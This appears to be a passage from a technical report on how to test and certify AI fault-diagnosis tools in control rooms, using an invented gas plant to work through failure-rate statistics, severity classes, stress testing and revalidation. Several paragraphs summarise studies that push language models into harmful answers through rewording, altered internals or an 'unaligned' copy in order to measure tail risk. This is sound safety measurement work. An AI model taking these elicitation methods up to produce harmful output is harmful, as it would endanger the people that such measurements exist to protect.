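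A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior can draw on the developer's methods, earlier versions of the tool or the tool's record at other plants. A team with good earlier evidence needs fewer new tests, so Bayesian analysis is the usual reply to the argument that testing takes too long.

The danger is that the prior can outweigh the actual test results. A team could choose one equivalent to 200 failure-free tests, run 99 more without a failure, and claim 95% confidence that the tool meets the 1% limit. Few people could tell from the prior's probability curve whether those 200 imaginary tests were justified.

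Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. An assessor makes one limited statement about the tool, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that is consistent with it. Suppose an independent assessor is 80% sure that the gas plant's tool fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and will not say anything more precise. In the worst case, the 80% belongs to a tool at exactly 0.1%, and the other 20% to a tool just above 1%, where a bad tool is most likely to survive the test. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the tool meets the 1% limit is at least:

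0.8 × 0.999^*n* / (0.8 × 0.999^*n* + 0.2 × 0.99^*n*)

This probability reaches 95% at *n* = 173, so the plant needs 126 fewer tests than it would without the assessor's evidence. If the tool fails once in those 173 tests, the probability drops to about 65%.

The number of tests depends heavily on the opening statement. An assessor who is 90% sure needs 83 tests, while one who is 50% sure needs 326, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires. Very low failure rates still take many tests to show. Starting with 80% confidence in a rate of 0.001% or better, the plant would need 17,312 tests to reach a limit of 0.01%, compared with 29,956 under the zero-failure rule.

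The opening statement is also hard to defend for AI tools. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence that a program may be perfect, meaning it never fails. This might suit a short shutdown program, but Adelard considers it effectively impossible to remove every error from an AI component. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. An assessor who is 80% sure about a language model is probably relying on the record of an earlier version, which may behave differently.

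The gas plant should use the zero-failure rule or one of the plans that allow failures as its pass mark, and the Bayesian calculation as a check. If the plant uses prior evidence to reduce the number of tests, the assessor should record the opening statement before seeing any results, and the plant should publish the result alongside the one a more sceptical assessor would get.

### The proposal in *Bounding the Black Box*

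Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to turn this kind of test into a certificate that regulators could require. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks demand safety without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Their procedure has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations, such as sensor noise or rephrased text, within which the system must stay reliable.
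2. The developer uses statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if this bound is no higher than the authority's figure.

RoMA takes an input that the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly disturbed copies of it. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs in one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals, so an independent laboratory could repeat the test.

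The evidence for RoMA comes from earlier studies that Levy co-wrote. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. For a language model tested with random typing errors, it estimated 94.44% robustness, and the true figure was 94.61%.

Those results are good enough for comparing models but not for certifying very low failure rates. The error in the language-model test, 0.17 percentage points, is larger than a failure rate of 0.1%. The main example in *Bounding the Black Box* is an automatic braking system with a limit of 10^-9 per hour, but Levy and Perl report no measurements for it. On a normal curve, a probability of 10^-9 lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a practical sample would contain no data. The certificate would therefore depend on the curve having the right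 shape in that unobserved region.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution often fails to fit when they add typing errors to a language model's input. They suggest narrowing the range of variations until the data fit, and stating which inputs the certificate does not cover. For a control-room tool, narrowing the range could exclude the inputs that matter most, since operators make typing errors under pressure.

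The sampling margin is a separate problem because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is very cautious, as Levy and Perl admit. Showing a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 14,979 samples with this margin, even if none fails, compared with 299 under the zero-failure rule. Showing that the braking system meets its limit of 10^-9 at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18. The braking example also compares a failure probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour, which makes sense only if we know how many images the system judges in an hour.

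RoMA's most serious weakness for an advisory tool is that it samples only inputs the model already classifies correctly, so it measures how stable the correct answers are but not the error rate. A tool that misdiagnosed 5% of the gas plant's upsets would still get a perfect score if its diagnoses never changed when the readings shifted slightly. The plant could use RoMA as an extra check on the effect of instrument noise, but it would still need to test the tool on random scenarios from the operational profile.

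Levy and Perl call for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk kinds of AI, followed by technical standards that specify what a system must achieve instead of how its developers must work. This two-stage structure is more useful than the statistics because it separates the decision about acceptable risk from the measurement and sets the acceptable failure rate before anyone sees a result.

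Regulators would do better to publish a limit on the accident risk from wrong advice than a single failure rate for all fault-diagnosis tools. Each plant could then calculate its own tolerable failure rate, which depends heavily on its shutdown system.

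## Rare failures with severe consequences

The gas plant's limit of 1.1% is based on the assumption that a wrong action leads to a dangerous state 1 time in 10, whatever the upset. In practice, a wrong action is far more likely to lead to a dangerous state in some upsets than in others. A tool can stay within the limit on average and still cause too many accidents if most of its errors occur in the more dangerous upsets.

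### How an average hides a dangerous tool

To extend the invented example, suppose 5% of the plant's upsets are severe, such as a large gas leak. A wrong action leads to a dangerous state with probability 0.86 in severe upsets and 0.06 in the rest. The average is still 0.1, so the original event tree gives the same limit.

Now take a tool that is always right in ordinary upsets but wrong in 10% of severe ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, half the 1% that the owners tolerate. But the plant has a severe upset once every two years, so the number of major accidents a year is:

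0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.86 × 0.003 = 3.9 × 10^-5

That is almost four times the owners' limit. If a tool had the same overall failure rate but failed only in ordinary upsets, it would cause 2.7 × 10^-6 accidents a year, one-fourteenth as many.

If testers choose the 299 scenarios for the zero-failure test in proportion to how often each kind of upset occurs, only about 15 will be severe, and the dangerous tool will have a 22% chance of passing.

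The remedy is to divide the accident limit between the classes and test each one separately. The table shows an equal split.

| | Severe upsets | Other upsets |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets a year | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Chance that a wrong action leads to a dangerous state | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Accidents allowed a year | 5 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-6 |
| Highest tolerated failure rate | 1.3% | 0.97% |
| Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | 231 | 306 |

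The limit for severe upsets is slightly looser because they are 14 times as dangerous but 19 times as rare. The dangerous tool now has practically no chance of passing, since it would have to get 231 severe upsets right in a row.

The two tests together also give 95% confidence that a tool meets the accident limit. A tool that causes more than 10^-5 accidents a year must exceed its share of the limit in at least one class, and the test for that class will reject it at least 95 times in 100.

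The split raises the number of tests from 299 to 537, and each further class with an equal share would add about 270. A plant should therefore separate classes only when they differ greatly in severity. An unequal split can require even more tests. If the owners gave severe upsets 80% of the accident limit, the tolerated failure rate would rise to 2.1% for that class but fall to 0.39% for the others, and the total would be 911 tests.

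The plant has to define the classes before it sees any results. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of organising an AI agent on 80 customer-service tasks, using half the tasks to look for patterns and the other half to check them. Adding a planning and checking step to one model raised its success rate by 3.75 percentage points in the first half but left it unchanged in the second. The types of task on which the agents seemed weakest also changed when the researchers resampled the data.

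With only 40 tasks in the second half, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Gas plant staff who notice a cluster of errors in one kind of upset should therefore run new scenarios of that kind before drawing a conclusion. Until then, they can exclude upsets of that kind from the operating envelope, because missing a real weakness is much worse than suspecting one that isn't there.

### Other ways to include severity

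Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. It is useful for comparing a tool's price with its benefits, but many small losses can add up to the same figure as one disaster. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use for AI agents has this weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (weight 0.25) in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one that commits a major violation (weight 1) in 5% of tasks.

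Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Here it differs between two hypothetical tools that have the same expected loss.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in 1,000 upsets | 100 needless shutdowns at £10,000 each | 1 wrecked compressor at £1 million |
| Average loss per upset | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of upsets | £10,000 | £20,000 |
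| Average loss in the worst 1% of upsets | £10,000 | £100,000 |

Tool B looks twice as bad as Tool A over the worst 5% of upsets and ten times as bad over the worst 1%, so the criterion has to state the percentage. Even then, the measure is an average and can hide the rarest events. At the gas plant's accident limit, a £100 million accident would happen once in a million upsets. Doubling that rate would add only £2,000 to the average loss in the worst 5%, and a supplier could offset this by preventing cheaper mistakes.

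A frequency-consequence curve shows how often accidents of at least a given size happen. The curve must stay below a criterion line, which sets lower frequencies for larger accidents. HSE, for example, regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the gas plant's limit were one loss of £1 million or more in 1,000 years, Tool B would fail, because it causes one every 100 years.

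The curve shows large and small accidents separately, but it combines every cause, so it doesn't show which upsets need attention. Ten tools could each stay below the line while their combined curve was above it. The part of the curve for the largest accidents matters most, but it relies on calculation because few plants have any data on such accidents.

The simplest approach is to list forbidden outcomes and fail the tool if any of them occurs. The gas plant could forbid advice to restart a compressor during a gas leak. Good results elsewhere then cannot make up for a dangerous answer, but passing the test does not show that the tool will never give one. After 537 tests without a forbidden answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.56% at 95% confidence, or one forbidden answer every 18 years. The list also omits dangerous advice its writers did not think of.

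Where possible, a separate program should block forbidden advice before the operator sees it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) warns that "prompts are not enforceable constraints", so telling a language model never to recommend a restart is not enough.

Their article is about AI that acts on its own, but its argument about tail risk also applies to AI that only gives advice. They call expected performance a weak guide where rare conditions can account for most of the harm. One of their examples is a Waymo recall that a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let self-driving cars pass stopped school buses. Such a fault could have little effect on average performance across all driving.

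Dai and colleagues propose testing a system under the least favourable conditions within a stated range, as well as under the expected ones. They point out that surges in demand, failing sensors and other disruptions often coincide. For the gas plant, this would mean simulating these disruptions together instead of one at a time. The proposal is conceptual and has no test results. The test's usefulness depends largely on the range, which has to be wide enough to add something to the expected conditions without including every possible disaster, since no tool could pass that.

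For most plants, the best pass mark is a separate limit for each severity class, because testers can check these limits directly. It also helps to add a short list of forbidden outcomes. Expected loss and conditional value at risk are better for choosing between tools that have already passed.

### Finding a failure without knowing its rate

Adaptive stress testing, the method described earlier for finding likely failures, trains a program by scoring the disturbances it chooses in a simulation, such as sensor errors or another aircraft's turns. At each step, the program earns more points for choosing a more likely disturbance. If the system being tested has not failed by the end of a run, the program loses points, and it loses more the further the system was from failing.

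*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports searches of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft carrying a prototype of ACAS X. The searches found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters, while random sampling with the same computing time found none.

That 18% is not the prototype's failure rate, because the program made 2,000 attempts at each encounter and kept the best result. Many of the near-collisions required very unlikely manoeuvres, and in some, pilots first flew in the opposite direction to the advice. The 82 unsuccessful searches don't show that those encounters were safe, because the program might have overlooked a possible collision.

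The gap was even wider for a commercial self-driving truck. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car cutting in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, which puts its crash rate under those conditions below 0.15% at 95% confidence. With adaptive stress testing, it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs.

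The learning program also tended to repeat one pattern of failure. Warner and colleagues compared it with a method that learns to generate whole sequences of sensor errors. The second method caused a crash in only 3.1% of runs, but its crashes were more varied and more likely to happen in reality. In four of the nine crashes, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, so only the other five were failures of the truck's planning software.

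Search has also worked on software closer to the control room. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it to look for inconsistencies in an aircraft's predicted path. They found more failures, and more likely ones, than with the baseline methods.

For the gas plant, the program could vary the size of a leak, the drift of a gauge and the timing of unrelated alarms. Engineers can then estimate how often each failure the program finds would occur. Suppose the tool fails only when a certain kind of severe leak coincides with a gauge drift. If the leak occurs in 1 upset in 200, the drift occurs in 1 in 50, and the two are independent, they coincide in 1 upset in 10,000. That failure would cause about 8 × 10^-7 accidents a year, or 8% of the owners' limit.

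This figure covers one known failure. The tool's total failure rate also includes failures the search did not find, so the plant still needs a random test. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, that speeding up a simulation to produce failures can give misleading probabilities.

### Importance sampling

According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10^-*r* by plain random sampling, with an error of 10%, takes about 10^(*r*+2) samples. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about a million samples to estimate.

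Importance sampling reduces this number. Testers include more of the conditions in which they expect failures, then correct for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the probability of the failed scenario in real use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a drifting gauge affects 1 in 1,000 of the gas plant's upsets, and the testers include a drifting gauge in half of their 1,000 scenarios. Each failure in those 500 scenarios then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. If the tool fails in 100 of them and in none of the others, its estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.02%. The standard error is about 10% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 scenarios for the same precision.

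However, the estimate is very sensitive to any failure in a scenario without a drifting gauge. Each of these scenarios has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so one failure would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. That failure would add ten times as much to the estimate as the other 100 failures combined.

Underestimating the failure rate is harder to notice than overestimating it. Suppose the tool also fails in 1 in 5,000 upsets with good gauges. The testers have a 90% chance of seeing no such failure in 500 scenarios. If they saw none, they would report a failure rate of 0.02% with an apparent error of 10%, although the true rate is 0.04%.

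Programs that choose the test conditions automatically can make the same mistake. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes a mathematical example with three separate regions of failure.

That 2025 paper reports that, as the failures became rarer, an existing method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate of the failure probability. Spreading the test conditions more widely reduced the problem.

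Language models add another source of rare failures, because the same question can produce a different answer each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

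To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers, researchers in one study altered each model's internal signals so that it gave such answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

For one question, the most harmful of 25 small changes in wording raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. A control-room test that uses only one wording of each question could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

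Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 10^-9 by training an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event. For one group of events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true probability could thus be one in 6 million. That precision is enough to show that a risk is negligible, but not that a tool narrowly meets its limit.

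Both methods need access to the model's internal weights, so a plant that rents a model over the internet would have to rely on the supplier to run them. They also measure how a model's answers vary for a given input, so the plant still has to find out how often each upset occurs.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record floods and similar events, can be used to estimate risks beyond the range of a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to predict, from a few hundred questions, how risky the riskiest of many thousands would be. For each question they measured the probability *p* that the model would give a harmful answer, and converted it to the score −ln(−ln *p*). They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

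In an invented example, the gas plant's testers find that the riskiest upset in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing dangerous advice, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. On a straight line, −ln *p* shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in upsets, so the riskiest upset in 100,000 would have a 2% chance. The testers can estimate this without seeing dangerous advice from that upset, but they need a probability for each scenario instead of a single pass or fail.

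Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

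Some of the other errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000.

The method also assumes that the questions in use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A plant could use such a forecast to reject a tool or investigate it further, but should not use it to accept one, because a tenfold error would cover the whole range between a good tool and one at the limit.

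### Failures that strike together

Treating a shared sensor fault as a separate severity class shows how much it adds to the accident rate. Suppose 1 upset in 1,000 at the gas plant coincides with a false pressure reading that the tool, the operator and the shutdown system all rely on. This happens once a century. If the tool is then always wrong, the operator always believes it and the shutdown system always fails, the fault causes 10^-3 accidents a year, which is 100 times the owners' limit. The plant needs an independent sensor, because no tool can reliably diagnose a fault from false data, however much it is tested.

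Failures can also happen at many sites at once. Suppose 20 gas plants in one region use the same tool, and a very cold night causes a severe upset at all of them. If each plant's tool has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that wrong advice leads to a dangerous state at five or more plants is about 2 in a billion. If a shared weakness makes all 20 tools wrong together on 1% of such nights, that chance rises to about 0.6%, even if the operators decide independently.

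The average number of wrong diagnoses is the same in both cases, so a test at one plant cannot show which case applies. The shutdown systems would probably prevent a major accident by stopping the plants, but the region could then lose a quarter of its gas supply on a very cold night. No single plant's accident limit covers that outcome, so a regulator or network operator would have to set a separate limit for it.

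Copies of a tool can also interfere with one another. In the ACAS X searches, the learning program found encounters in which three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another's equipment. All three were told to climb at the same rate, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. The equipment coordinated aircraft in pairs, which normally worked for two aircraft but could fail with three. Neighbouring grid control rooms could have a similar problem if each room's tool recommended importing power over the same line. Testers can find such failures only by simulating several control rooms at once.

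Using tools from different suppliers should help, but probably less than it seems, since the suppliers may have built them on the same language model or trained them on similar data. The plants can also agree to report wrong diagnoses to one another immediately, so operators at the other 19 know to distrust the same advice.

A tool shared by 20 plants produces evidence faster, because the plants have about 200 upsets a year between them. But 20 upsets on the same cold night are closer to one test than to 20, so the plants should group upsets with a common cause before counting them towards the tool's record.

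## When operating conditions or the tool change after acceptance

An acceptance test measures how one version of a tool performs with one set of instruments on one mix of upsets. All three can change within a year. Each change weakens the test evidence in a different way, so the plant needs a different response to each.

| Change | Example at the gas plant | What the old test results are still worth |
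|---|---|---|
| The mix of upsets shifts | Colder winters bring more gas leaks | The results for each class still hold, but their weights are wrong |
| New situations appear | Wetter gas from a new field forms ice-like plugs in the pipes | The results hold for the old upsets, but there are none for the new one |
| Sensors or equipment change | A new pressure gauge reads slightly higher | The results hold only if the tool gives the same answers with the new readings |
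| The tool itself changes | The supplier retrains the model | The results describe a tool that the plant no longer uses |

A trained model usually does best on inputs that were common in its training data, whereas engineers expect conventional software to work equally well across its specified range. Adelard's report for ONR therefore treats the frequency of different inputs, as well as their limits, as part of a model's operating environment. A gradual change in the inputs is called data drift, and its causes range from a new way of running the plant to sensor wear. Adelard adds that after drift has made a tool less reliable, operators may still trust it because of its past performance.

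### When severe upsets become more common

Suppose the gas plant has accepted a tool that gives wrong advice in 0.2% of ordinary upsets and 1% of severe ones. Severe upsets then rise from 5% to 15% of the total, which stays at 10 a year. The table uses the same probabilities as before that a wrong action leads to a dangerous state, 0.86 in a severe upset and 0.06 in an ordinary one.

| | 5% of upsets are severe | 15% of upsets are severe |
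|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| Accidents a year from severe upsets | 3.9 × 10^-6 | 1.16 × 10^-5 |
| Accidents a year from ordinary upsets | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 0.9 × 10^-6 |
| All accidents a year from wrong advice | 4.9 × 10^-6 | 1.25 × 10^-5 |

The overall failure rate barely changes, but the accident rate more than doubles and exceeds the owners' limit of 10^-5. The plant would exceed that limit once severe upsets made up about 12% of all upsets. Nobody would notice the change by counting the tool's mistakes, because the higher failure rate adds only one mistake in 125 years.

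Counting severe upsets works better but is still slow. Under the old mix, the plant would have four or more severe upsets in about 2% of two-year periods. If severe upsets became three times as frequent, that would rise to only 35%, so a plant that waited for four before starting a review would usually miss the change for the first two years. The plant should also repeat the calculation whenever it has other reasons to expect the mix to change, such as a new gas supply or a rise in minor leaks.

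If the testers kept separate results for each class, they can reweight those results to the new mix without running more tests. The new mix also changes the pass mark. With three times as many severe upsets, the tolerated failure rate for that class falls from 1.3% to 0.43%, and the number of failure-free tests required rises from 231 to 695. The 231 old tests still count if the tool hasn't changed, so the testers need 464 more. Until those are done, the plant can withhold the tool's advice in severe upsets or add other protection.

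### Test results that hold for a range of mixes

A plant that expects its mix to vary can allow for this before the test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, provide a way to estimate the confidence bound when the operational profile differs from the one used in testing. For a test without any failures, a simple cautious bound at 95% confidence is:

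highest plausible failure rate = 3 × the largest value of (class's share of real upsets / number of tests in that class)

The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the tool's errors fall in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of upsets. If the tool makes no errors in 299 tests that follow the gas plant's original mix, about 15 severe and 284 ordinary, the bound is 1%. If severe upsets later rise to 15% of the total, the ratio of share to tests for that class becomes 0.15 / 15, and the bound rises to 3% because 15 severe tests are too few to support the original claim.

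The plant could have avoided this problem with only 46 more tests. With 60 severe and 285 ordinary tests, the 1% bound holds for any severe share from 5% to 20%. For the bound to hold for any mix, the plant needs 299 tests in each class, or 598 for two classes and 1,495 for five.

These figures limit the tool's error rate, not the number of accidents it causes. To meet the accident limit, the testers should calculate the severe class's pass mark from the largest share of upsets they think could plausibly be severe. If that share is 20%, the class needs 926 failure-free tests instead of 231.

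Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) shows how to adjust a reliability bound for a conventional program according to how often each segment of its code runs under the new profile. In some cases this gives a maximum failure rate for any change of profile. The method is unlikely to help with a neural network, which typically runs the same code for every input, so a new mix of upsets would barely change how often each segment runs.

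### Checking the operating envelope while the tool runs

Reweighting cannot cover an upset outside the tested classes. The plant's first defence is to check continuously that conditions are inside the operating envelope. At the gas plant, ordinary software can check most of these conditions: whether a start-up is in progress, whether each gauge is working, and whether throughput is within the tested range. If a check fails, the screen should stop showing the advice and show the reason instead.

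Some conditions are hard to turn into a check. Adelard gives the example of software that recognises objects only in certain lighting, since deciding whether an image meets that condition is far harder than checking a number. The plant may then have to accept a narrower envelope that software can check, or alter the surroundings so that inputs stay in range, for example by installing more lights for a camera. A plant could also restrict a tool to inputs it has already been tested on, but would lose much of the benefit of a model that can generalise.

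Checking each reading separately also misses unusual combinations. If 20 readings can each be low, normal or high, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, so an upset can be new even when every reading is within its tested range.

Software that detects unfamiliar inputs tries to close this gap by estimating how far the current readings lie outside the model's experience. NAMAC, the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system, includes such a check. It recommends control actions to operators of advanced reactors. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024), in *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, describe a simplified version that works as follows:

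1. A neural network estimates important quantities that the plant's instruments do not measure.
2. The data coverage assessment calculates how uncertain the network is because of gaps in its knowledge. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, NAMAC treats the reactor's state as outside the network's data.
3. If the estimate is acceptable, a second model predicts how the reactor will respond to the recommended action.
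4. At set times afterwards, a discrepancy checker compares the prediction with the reactor's actual state. If they differ too much, or if the state is now outside the network's data, the checker issues a command to shut the reactor down.

The last step is useful because it can expose a wrong diagnosis that looked familiar, and the gas plant could adopt the same step. For example, the tool might diagnose a blocked filter and predict that pressure will fall once the operator opens a bypass line. If the pressure stays high, the tool should withdraw the diagnosis, but by then the operator has acted on the advice.

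A shutdown is a costly response to a false alarm. If a similar check ran every minute and gave a false alarm 1 time in 100,000, it would shut the plant down about five times a year. An advisory tool can only withdraw its advice, which costs less than a shutdown.

Wang and colleagues assume that NAMAC can always find a network that meets its requirements and that its recommendations always arrive on time. Their analysis therefore leaves out the case in which the system cannot offer good advice.

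Published error rates for such detectors on plant or grid data are hard to find, so a plant should measure on its own data how often the detector misses an unfamiliar upset and how often it rejects a familiar one. The detector would have to catch all of 29 unrelated faults that its developer had never seen to show, at 95% confidence, that it misses at most 10% of unfamiliar upsets. A detector that rejected 5% of familiar upsets would withdraw good advice at the gas plant about once every two years, which the owners could probably accept.

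Even good results from these detectors need caution, because the detectors depend on the same training data as the tool. According to Adelard, all such methods assume that the training data match what the tool will see in operation, and in some cases better detection makes the model's answers less accurate. Adelard wants the hazard analysis to examine what would happen if an unfamiliar input went undetected.

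Switching the tool off has its own risks. A severe upset is more likely than a routine one to knock out instruments or push readings out of range, so the tool may be unavailable when operators most want help. It may also stop giving advice halfway through a procedure. Operators then need a written procedure they can pick up from that point, and regular practice without the tool. ONR likewise says that safety cases must consider how growing reliance on AI affects staff skills, particularly where losing the AI could affect safety.

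### New gauges and equipment

Replacing a gauge changes the data the model receives, even though the model itself is unchanged. If the new gauge responds two seconds faster, it may reverse the order in which two alarms arrive, and a model that learned to use that order could identify the wrong fault.

The testers can check this in only about 50 hours of simulator time by rerunning all 299 old scenarios with the new gauge's readings and the same answer key. The scenarios are still a fair test if the developer has not seen them, because nobody has altered the tool in response to them. If the tool still makes no mistakes, the plant can claim the same failure rate as before.

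Larger equipment changes may also make the simulator wrong. If a new compressor behaves differently after a trip, engineers have to update the simulation before they repeat the test. Adelard notes that the model itself will need an update if the existing training and test data no longer suit the new environment.

Wear is harder to notice than replacement because it happens gradually. A gauge that drifts by 0.5% a year may pass every range check for several years. Comparing it with a second gauge or a routine calibration will show the drift. Testers can then add error in small steps to data from recorded upsets to find how much the tool tolerates. The maintenance crew can use that amount as the limit at which to recalibrate.

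### Why retraining can add errors anywhere

A neural network stores what it has learned in a shared set of numbers called weights. Retraining adjusts these weights to reduce the error across the whole training set. If the developer adds 50 examples of leaking valves, the adjustments that help the model recognise a leak also alter its calculations for compressor trips and power dips. Most of those answers will stay the same, but nobody can predict which will change. A correction can therefore introduce the new errors that Adelard warns of, even in seemingly unrelated upsets.

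A tool can keep the same score after an update and still make different errors. Two versions could each make 10 errors in 1,000 upsets but share only 2 of them. The newer version would then make 8 errors that operators had never seen. Operators who had learned to doubt the old version about valve leaks would be unprepared for the new errors.

The operators' probability of following wrong advice may change too. If the plant measured a probability of 0.3 using the old version's mistakes, it needs another planted-error test using the new version's mistakes. The plant must wait several months before testing the same operator again, which limits how often it can accept an update.

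A tool that keeps learning during use makes the problem permanent, since each upset may leave the plant with a slightly different version. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible future version would be safe. The gas plant should buy a tool that does not change between releases.

### Partial or full revalidation

ONR and Adelard give different but compatible advice on how much to retest after a change. ONR's sandbox report covers every kind of change, including routine maintenance, and says that not all of them require complete revalidation. It recommends a framework for judging whether a change affects the system's inputs, the quality of its data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. Adelard's stricter advice is about changes to the data, algorithm or training process, any of which it thinks is likely to require complete revalidation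 of the model.

If engineers can show, without running the model, which answers a change could affect, they need to retest only those answers. Otherwise, they should retest everything.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New screen layout, same model | Display tests and the planted-error test |
| New procedure for one fault, chosen from a fixed list | Scenarios with that fault |
| Replacement gauge | All the old scenarios, with the new readings |
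| Retrained or replaced model | All tests, with new scenarios |

The second row depends on how the tool finds the procedure. If ordinary software matches each diagnosis to a procedure, a new entry cannot affect the procedures for other faults. If a language model searches a library of documents, one new document could change any answer. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed.

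Full revalidation is feasible but takes a lot of work. With separate limits for severe and ordinary upsets, the gas plant needs 537 new scenarios. Running them takes about 90 hours, and grading takes another 90 if two graders each spend 5 minutes on every answer. Writing the scenarios takes longer. If three experts each spend half an hour on every answer key, they need about 800 hours in total, roughly half a year of one person's working time. The plant could probably manage one update a year but not one a month. Adelard advises considering this burden during development, since maintaining the safety argument may be feasible only for tools that rarely change.

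Evidence about the old version can sometimes reduce the testing a new version needs. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* derives bounds for a system B from the failure-free operation of both B and an earlier system A, given evidence that B is at least as reliable as A. For a corrected conventional program, engineers may be able to supply that evidence by showing that the correction is confined to one part. For a retrained model, they still have to find out whether it is at least as reliable as the old one. If an assessor is only 90% sure that it is, the remaining 10% doubt is twice what the plant's 95% confidence level allows, so the new version needs its own tests.

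### Language models that the supplier changes

A plant that rents a language model over the internet may not control when it changes. The supplier can replace the model, alter its safety filters or retire an old version while the plant's screen looks the same. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, including the model, the prompt and any software tools the model calls. When one of these changes, the plant should record the change and retest whatever it affects.

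The simplest protection is to run a fixed copy of the model on the plant's own computers. If the supplier does not allow this, the contract should name the version, forbid changes without notice and require the supplier to keep the accepted version available until the plant has tested its replacement. Thirty days' notice is too short if revalidation takes six months. If the supplier withdraws the accepted version before testing is complete, operators should work without the tool.

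The plant also needs a way to detect unannounced changes. It can run the same 50 scenarios through the tool every night and compare the recommended actions with the accepted ones. If a new version gives a different action in 5% of scenarios, the first night's run has a 92% chance of revealing it. If only 1% of actions differ, the chance falls to 39%, and repeating the same 50 scenarios may never reveal the change. The check can therefore detect a large change but cannot replace revalidation. Since a language model's answers may vary even without an update, the testers first have to measure how often the accepted version's recommendations differ between runs.

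ONR found that contracts could slow the adoption of AI in nuclear plants. A supplier may be reluctant to disclose training data or performance figures that it regards as intellectual property, but the plant needs them to support its safety case. The plant can delegate some governance work to a supplier but remains legally accountable. ONR therefore expects plants to have enough expertise to judge what they buy, though it says this expertise is currently limited in the nuclear sector.

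### Introducing the tool in stages

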